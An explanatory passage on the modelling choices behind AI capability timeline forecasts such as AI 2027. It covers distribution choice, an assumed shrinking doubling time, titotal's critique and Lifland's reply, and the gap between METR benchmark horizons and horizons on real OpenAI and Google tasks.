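The log-normal distribution puts the median date ten months earlier than the normal distribution does, but it also makes a very long wait 15 times as likely. It is the more sensible choice, since the normal distribution gives a 1.6 percent chance to a doubling time below zero. Still, two forecasters who agree on the range could disagree about the median by almost a year because they chose different curves.

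The sharpest criticism was about what happens to the doubling time afterwards. In part of its simulations, the model made each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the whole endless series of doublings, including the first, takes a limited time:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months and thirty take 38. At a constant 4 months per doubling, they would take 40 and 120 months. Under the shrinking doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

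The blogger titotal objected to this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). On such a curve, the forecast date hardly depends on how capable AI is today, because even twenty extra doublings add only about a year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and offered a $500 bounty in thanks, but maintained that AI could plausibly outperform the best programmers by 2027.

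The argument for a steepening curve is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on its horizon, so the doublings must eventually speed up. This is a reason to expect steepening at some point, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last, or that the steepening has already begun. The horizon's faster growth since 2024 is equally consistent with a steepening curve and a single change of slope.

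The dispute is now about what the horizon measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. A 111-fold gap is nearly seven doublings, or more than two years at one doubling every four months. By comparison, switching from a normal to a log-normal distribution in the simplified example moved the median by only ten months.
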